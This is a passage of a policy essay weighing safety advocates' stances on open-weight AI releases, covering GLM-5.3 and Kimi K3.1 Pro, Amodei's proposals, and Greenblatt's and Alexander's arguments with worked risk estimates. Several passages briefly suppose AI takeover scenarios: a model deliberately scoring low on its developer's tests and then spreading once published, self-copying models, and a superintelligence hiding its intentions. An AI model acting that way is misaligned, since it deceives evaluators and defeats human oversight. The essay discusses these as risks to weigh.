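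He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with access similar to employees', which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. None of these steps specifically limits open weights, and only the third would clearly cover a company in Beijing.

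This gap is surprising if Amodei is right about the danger. If closed models acquire the abilities he fears within 6 to 12 months of his essay, and open models follow 4 to 7 months later, as AISI found for hacking in general, then anyone could download a model with those abilities 10 to 19 months after the essay, between July 2027 and April 2028. Slowing the companies that build closed models would postpone that date only if open developers also slowed down. They might, because they learn from closed models and sometimes train on their outputs. But if Z.ai kept its pace while American companies slowed, the lag would shrink, and defenders would lose some of the time to prepare that Amodei wants to give them.

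In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A testing law of this kind could cover open-weight models, as he had wanted in July, but the list includes no threshold for how good at hacking a model would have to be to fail.

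When a model close to Mythos Preview's level came out, Anthropic described the danger and kept asking for general rules. It kept its July position and didn't call for a ban in either list, which is some evidence that the July statement had been sincere. Z.ai and its competitors also learned little from this response about which models Anthropic would accept next.

Anthropic complained about GLM-5.3's safeguards, but no developer yet knows how to stop users from removing safeguards from open-weight models. The complaint may therefore amount to a call for a limit on release.

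Other proposals were more drastic. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the same month, and its ban on systems that can get around restrictions to hack into computers might well have covered GLM-5.3. The engineer Jake Gold (2026) replied to Amodei's September essay with *An open letter to Dario*, which proposed the opposite, requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Internal models would be exempt. Gold thought this would slow AI down, and it probably would, since companies would have less reason to spend billions on a product that competitors could copy on the first day. But it would also remove the delay before open models match the best public ones, so defenders would get no time to prepare unless the developer had first shared the model privately.

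The dispute continued in October. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes Amodei as favouring caution, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the United States to develop more open models. Elizabeth Seger, who had led the 2023 paper on the risks of open release and was by then at the Tony Blair Institute, said the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Her remark shows that she still saw a serious benefit in openness, but not whether she thought GLM-5.3 was too risky to release.

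### Whether GLM-5.3 has caused harm

If people used GLM-5.3 for major attacks soon after its release, advocates would have good reason to set a low limit on open models' hacking ability. If no major attacks happened for a long time, they should raise the limit.

More than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to an October 6 article by Nathan Lambert (relayed in Blanco's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert, who follows open models closely and generally supports them, thought this weakened the case for banning them.

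It does, though not by much. Attackers can run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, so no company has a record of what they asked it to do. Suppose someone thought there was an even chance that criminals had used it in a serious attack during those weeks, and that investigators would publicly trace such an attack to the model one time in five. After hearing of no such case, that person should still put the chance at

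(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

These numbers are invented, but the estimate changes little unless investigators are good at tracing attacks to particular models. Criminals also need time to learn new tools.

By the end of the month Lambert was less confident, and he reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). October had brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people were calling it "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. But he warned that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts, so they are a poor guide to whether AI has created a new danger. His best guess was that defenders were working harder behind the scenes to find and patch flaws.

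Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, made a similar observation in *AI #192* on October 29. He wrote that researchers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, and had even got into Anthropic's internal messaging system, Slack, through other companies' software. There had been no major damage, but he didn't expect the luck to last.

Neither Lambert nor Mowshowitz, in their accounts of October, ties these events to GLM-5.3. Attackers and defenders also had better closed models, and flaws that researchers disclose may have little to do with open weights. Advocates therefore have no strong reason yet to move a limit in either direction. The record is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster from an open model near Mythos Preview's level, but much weaker evidence against predictions that the risk would build up over a year or two.

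If Anthropic's partners fixed many of the worst flaws before August, that may be why GLM-5.3 did so little damage in the autumn. In that case, an open model at this level was tolerable because defenders had a head start of several months, and a model at the same level would have been more harmful in April. Raising the limit would then make sense only as long as defenders get a similar head start on later models.

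### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

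Whether that is a large reduction depends on the comparison. Moonshot's removal doubled the share of the test that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 percent to 19 percent. But without the removal, the model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so the model that people can download is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

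This fits Casper and colleagues' doubts about filtering in computer security. A model that is very good at reading and writing code can work out a good deal about how to attack it. Filtering may do more against biological weapons, because a model would struggle to deduce certain facts it has never seen.

Moonshot, a leading open developer, made its model less dangerous after safety advocates had said they would support open models that weren't dangerous. The prospect of their support could have given Moonshot a reason to do so only if the company had some idea of what it would get in return.

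Conditional support can encourage precautions, but only when the condition is known in advance and a developer can meet it without ruining the model. If an advocate had publicly promised not to oppose any model that scored below 85 percent on this test, Moonshot's filtering would have lowered the model's score from 90.5 to 81 percent, enough to qualify. If the limit had been 80 percent, Moonshot would have had a strong incentive to filter a little more. A limit of 50 percent would have made the promise useless, because filtering on this scale could not have brought the score close to it.

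Advocates had not offered Moonshot anything that specific. The company may have had other reasons to be careful, including talk in Washington that July of restricting Chinese models, the reaction to GLM-5.3, and business customers' worries. A vague promise of tolerance may also have contributed, but the timing does not distinguish its effect from theirs.

A developer can also lose customers by taking precautions. In a podcast introduced in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand asked why the model had received a mixed reaction despite its excellent benchmark scores. The removal may have had nothing to do with that reaction. Still, a developer that removes some of its model's ability and gains neither customers nor political support has little reason to do it again.

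Advocates have not agreed on a danger threshold for hacking, so no one can say that Kimi K3.1 Pro is below it, either. Neither Amodei's statements nor the Californian and European laws set a passing score. Amodei suggested in August that open models need testing as they approach the frontier, which would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro but wouldn't determine whether it passed. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI leaves that to judgment. The model's 81 percent also can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 56 exploits in 410 attempts, because different hacking tests measure different skills.

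An advocate who judges releases by marginal risk has an easier decision. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already available, so an attacker who couldn't get what they wanted from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could download GLM-5.3 instead. By that reasoning, Moonshot probably reduced the danger very little by removing the attack material. The same precaution would have mattered much more if Z.ai had taken it in August.

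## Advocates who would accept riskier open releases

Safety advocates who support today's open models usually stop supporting open release once a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two writers who worry a great deal about AI would not campaign against open release even then. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, expects such releases to kill many people but still advises against trying to stop them. Scott Alexander would publicly predict the harm but take no action.

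### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt published *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* in June 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its closed model Opus 4 would significantly help amateurs make weapons. He suspected other companies had models about as capable. OpenAI's o3 had outscored expert virologists on a virology test, and he thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that it could give a skilled user more help with weapons than the danger threshold in companies' safety policies allows. Open-weight models would presumably reach that level too, so he asked whether anyone should campaign against releasing them.

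He estimated that these releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody published such models and closed ones had good safeguards. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. He put COVID's death toll at about 30 million, and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

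These numbers don't quite fit together. A 0.1 percent chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance has to be

100,000 ÷ 30 million ≈ 0.33 percent,

more than three times the figure he names. He may have been including pandemics much worse than COVID, since he stresses that the worst outcomes dominate the total. If the average one killed 100 million people, 0.1 percent would be enough. One commenter thought 0.1 percent was too low in any case.

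A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy compared the estimate with historical death rates. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year, which would be 2.36 million people today. Another 100,000 deaths would raise that by about 4 percent. The reader had little idea whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys but didn't think they were public yet, so outsiders can't check much of his estimate.

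Experience won't settle the matter soon, either. The best open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so they have probably passed Opus 4's general level by now. But even if they add 0.33 percentage points to the yearly risk of a pandemic, they would cause none in about 299 years out of 300.

Greenblatt also estimated the harm in dollars. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in harm. That is 100 to 1,000 times the yearly harm in the invented example of 40 releases. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were that large. They would have to add roughly 0.1 to 1 percent to economic output, beyond what the same models would add as closed services.

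### Why he would let the releases happen

Greenblatt changes his mind because he thinks open releases lower the risk of AI taking control from humanity. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent and expects perhaps 20 percent of people to die from takeover and other causes. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies retrain a capable model however they like, study a version that refuses nothing, and examine its internal workings. He also thinks open models make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent a group of people from using AI to stage a coup.

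He doesn't fully justify the claim that these gains are worth 100,000 deaths a year, but we can work out how large they would need to be. Twenty percent of 8.23 billion people is about 1.65 billion. To save as many lives as the bioweapons would take, a year of open releases has to reduce that expected toll by

100,000 ÷ 1.65 billion ≈ 0.00006,

or about one part in 16,000. A few useful research results could plausibly do that.

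But a harmful effect of the same size is just as plausible. Open weights also help outsiders build more capable systems, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. If open release raised the expected toll by one part in 16,000 overall, it would cause twice as many deaths as the bioweapons alone. So his conclusion depends much more on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely than on whether the bioweapons estimate should be 30,000 or 100,000.

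The case for accepting riskier open releases also depends on how closed companies behave. Greenblatt says the benefits of open models would be substantially lower if closed companies gave safety researchers better access to their own models. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore weaken the case for tolerating a rival's open model by providing that access.

### What he asks of developers

Greenblatt will not campaign for these releases. He describes them as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and warns readers not to take his post as an endorsement. He would consider it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish such a model unless an impartial and legitimate decision-maker, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had chosen to do so.

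He uses "campaigning" to mean things like lobbying, writing op-eds and organising lab employees. He doesn't want advocates to press companies for a new rule against publishing models that help amateurs make weapons, or to attack a past release as having done more harm than good. He has some sympathy for people who simply say they find such a release unacceptably dangerous.

He makes an exception for companies that have already committed to withholding such models, and thinks pressure to keep that commitment is probably good. Oddly, this means a developer that breaks a careful promise can face a campaign, while a rival that promised nothing can publish an equally dangerous model without facing one.

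Greenblatt reduces this unfairness by asking every developer to test seriously whether its models can help people make weapons, to filter virology data out of the training of open models that might give such help, and to publicly support stricter screening of DNA orders. An open-weight developer can do all of this and still publish the weights. Greenblatt guesses that filtering might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and that good screening could eliminate most of it at this level of ability.

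### Where his tolerance ends

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress in AI by about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that substantially speed up research on new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them openly would probably be bad too. Even then, he isn't sure that advocates should campaign against such releases, because he expects most large companies and governments to stop them on their own. That may be optimistic, since Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for only two weeks after announcing how good it was at hacking.

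His limit on AI research may not be far off. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, from April 2026, put the overall speed-up to AI progress from using AI at about 1.15 to 1.2 times. That looks well short of 1.5, but overall progress also comes from more computing power. Suppose better algorithms account for half of it, and AI speeds up only that half. If algorithmic progress is s times as fast as it would otherwise be, an overall speed-up of 1.2 means

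0.5 + 0.5s = 1.2, so s = 1.4.

The share of one half is only an illustration. If it is about right, the best closed models were already close to his limit 11 months after Opus 4 came out, and open models would be close to it a few months later. His position would then give open developers roughly a year more than a limit at the level of Opus 4, and perhaps somewhat longer. The extra time would help developers, but it would do little for anyone hoping to keep the most capable models open indefinitely.

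### Objections to his argument

The strongest objection is that safety researchers rarely use the largest open models. One commenter looked for research using the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the company's most capable models at the time, and found little. Researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. A developer could publish small models and withhold the largest, which would give researchers most of the benefit while delaying the danger. The commenter added that removing biology from a small model's training data would lose fewer customers than removing it from a large one's.

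If this is right, below-threshold support already gives safety research nearly everything it needs, and Greenblatt would be accepting the additional deaths for very little benefit. The replies didn't fully answer this argument. According to one, the benefit was indeed quite uncertain, and there was a substantial chance that further open models would basically not matter. The same reply added that people used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, that models of this size could be close to the frontier, and that researchers would probably move to larger ones.

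Other commenters thought Greenblatt had missed ways that open release could increase the risk of AI takeover. Pandemics seem to make societies more reactive, so a series of attacks might damage governments' judgement just when they most need it. A country like North Korea probably can't train a leading model, but it might retrain an openly released one. A dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, then spread on its own once the developer published it. Each possibility would matter a great deal to Greenblatt's argument, because even a tiny increase in takeover risk would cancel the gains from open release.

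A commenter raised a doubt in the opposite direction, citing a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier had asked for ideas for cheap and destructive terrorist attacks. People came up with plenty, yet terrorists almost never try to maximise damage in this way. Greenblatt, who had already allowed for the shortage of competent terrorists, replied that his low probabilities required only a few slightly competent attempts.

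Another commenter, from a technical field outside AI, dismissed much of AI safety as self-serving and compared the case for closed models to the US government's past attempts to restrict the export of encryption. It is fair to suspect companies that sell closed models of self-interest, but this is a poor reply to Greenblatt, because he was telling safety advocates to leave open models alone.

### Alexander's case for waiting

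Alexander gives similar advice in his August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, though he doesn't claim that dangerous releases do more good than harm. He suggests telling supporters of open weights, "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action". He predicts that open weights won't last, because criminals will eventually use them for something alarming enough that governments ban them.

He has become more relaxed about openness. In 2016, he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with a powerful AI's algorithm could run their own leading lab. He now thinks most people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. Because his belief has changed, he gives up little by acting on it.

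Alexander's argument for waiting is mainly about politics. He says governments hate preparing for a disaster but respond quickly once one has started, and he cites September 11, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. He therefore thinks advocates should push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He puts an AI takeover in that category because a superintelligent AI planning one would hide its intentions until it could win. He leaves out hacking because he expects the public to panic after some billions of dollars in losses, long before the internet collapses.

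The Hugging Face break-in is an awkward example because closed models caused it and an open one helped with the investigation. OpenAI did respond by pausing parts of its testing and adding safeguards, as *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports. But a first disaster may be frightening without giving officials any reason to ban open weights in particular.

Alexander also thinks an open model is unlikely to take over, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. If companies manage to align their closed systems, those systems would have six months to warn people and help them prepare. But in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* had already put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine, so there may be only about half as much time as he assumes.

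Alexander's remaining reason, unrelated to political costs, is that he values the independence from AI companies that open weights give their users. He thinks the other ways to get it are fewer and harder. He would be shocked if open-weight defenders prevented even a small disaster, yet he writes that "we owe them the chance to try".

### Whether a warning would come in time

Bioterrorism is the hardest case for this plan. Alexander points out that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. In his scenario, someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax kills two, and the government panics and bans everything.

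A median is a poor measure of the kind of risk that worries Greenblatt. If a pandemic kills 30 million people in one year out of 300 and nobody dies in the other 299, the median year has no deaths but the average year has 100,000. Even if Alexander is right about the typical bioterrorist, the first successful attack with an open model could still cause such a pandemic.

He concedes a related point, which he calls the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Getting from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine further doublings. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt every two years on average, and AI doubles attackers' effectiveness every four months. The interval then lasts three years, and the chance that it passes without an attempt is

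e^(−3/2) ≈ 0.22.

If effectiveness doubles every month instead, the interval lasts nine months and the chance rises to about 0.69. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With three times as many attempts, the chance falls to about 0.32. Judging by these rates, which are all invented, his reply seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. He also expects hacking to alarm governments first, which would help if they responded with limits that covered biology.

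The ban would also come too late to stop the release of the model that made the anthrax attack deadlier, a weakness Alexander doesn't address in the post. His plan works only if society can live permanently with every model that developers publish before the ban.

### What each of them gives up

Greenblatt accepts the deaths that most danger thresholds are supposed to prevent, so he seems to concede far more than someone who supports releasing only harmless models. But by his own beliefs he may concede nothing, because he thinks the releases probably prevent more deaths than they cause. Alexander expects open weights to cause some harm that a ban could prevent. But he also expects a campaign for a ban to fail, so he doesn't think not campaigning sacrifices much safety.

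Their restraint is still useful to developers, because it covers models that other advocates would oppose. But they have only declined to oppose releases, and neither has promised to speak against a ban if Congress considers one. Amodei tolerates a narrower range of models, yet in July he publicly argued against a ban that officials were discussing. That gave companies that relied on Chinese models more immediate help than staying neutral would have.

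Their reasons also depend on politics to different degrees. Suppose safety advocates could easily get Congress to ban open models that help amateurs make weapons. Greenblatt mentions the political downside of fighting open-source supporters, but his main argument, that these releases probably do more good than harm, would still apply. Alexander would no longer have to worry about wasting political capital, so his only remaining reason would be respect for users' independence, which he already expects governments to override after the first disaster.

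A developer can also answer Greenblatt with evidence, for example by showing that safety researchers depend on large open models. It is much harder to hold an advocate to a position if their restraint depends on how strong their opponents currently look.

Neither position rules out policies that restrict open weights as a side effect. Alexander says explicitly that advocates may support such policies if they admit the damage. He had done so himself in July, when Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* endorsed a proposal he helped write, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Under the proposal, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. Companies would train and run their models there, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. Hardly anyone could then run a powerful model on their own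 machines.

Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, can point out that it is meant for AI far beyond the level at which he would tolerate open release, and Alexander can say that its purpose isn't to end open weights. But a law firm that wanted to keep a capable model on its own computers would still lose it.
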